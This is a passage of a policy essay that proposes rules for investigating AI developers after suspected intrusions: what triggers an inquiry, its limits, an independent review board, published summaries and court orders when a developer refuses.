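Critics and supporters of investigation would find it easiest to agree on rules before anyone knew which developer would be investigated first. The rules should state what triggers an inquiry. The trigger could be evidence that an outsider has reached weights, unfixed flaws or users' conversations, or logins from abroad that the developer still can't explain after a week. It would apply equally to developers who are friends of the administration and those who criticize it. One anonymous claim, like the one about Chinese access to Mythos, would not be enough.

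Investigators could examine only what the intruder could have reached and what the intruder did there. To go further, they would have to explain why in writing to a judge or another outsider with a security clearance. Anything the developer told them could not be used in fines, lawsuits or contract decisions, unless the developer lied or destroyed evidence. This protection would cover only what a company tells investigators. A regulator could still demand the original logs, which should address some supporters' objection that the protection lets careless companies off.

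Independence is harder to arrange. One department dismissed the old review board's members in a day. A board whose members have fixed terms would be less exposed to pressure, but it couldn't find out by itself whether a stolen file had reached Beijing. It would depend on intelligence agencies, which tend to keep such information secret. The board could run the inquiry inside the developer and have the agencies answer specific questions, with a few members cleared to see the evidence behind the answers.

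The board would publish a summary once the intruder was out of the network. It would explain how the intruder got in, what he reached, how confident the investigators were and what they failed to establish. It would leave out the developer's secrets and the names of its staff. Other developers could then fix the same weakness, and critics could check whether the facts had met the trigger. If investigators found no intrusion, the board would report that, which would greatly help a company whose customers had heard rumours.

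People would still disagree about whether a developer should be able to refuse. Supporters fear that the most careless developers would be the first to refuse, while critics fear giving compulsory powers to an administration that might use them to punish developers it dislikes. As a compromise, investigators could first ask for the logs and, if the developer refused, get a court order by showing a judge that the trigger had been met. Getting the order might take a week or two. If the intruder had been reading about unfixed flaws, the software's makers would need to know sooner, so the developer should have to warn them immediately, even while it fought the order in court.
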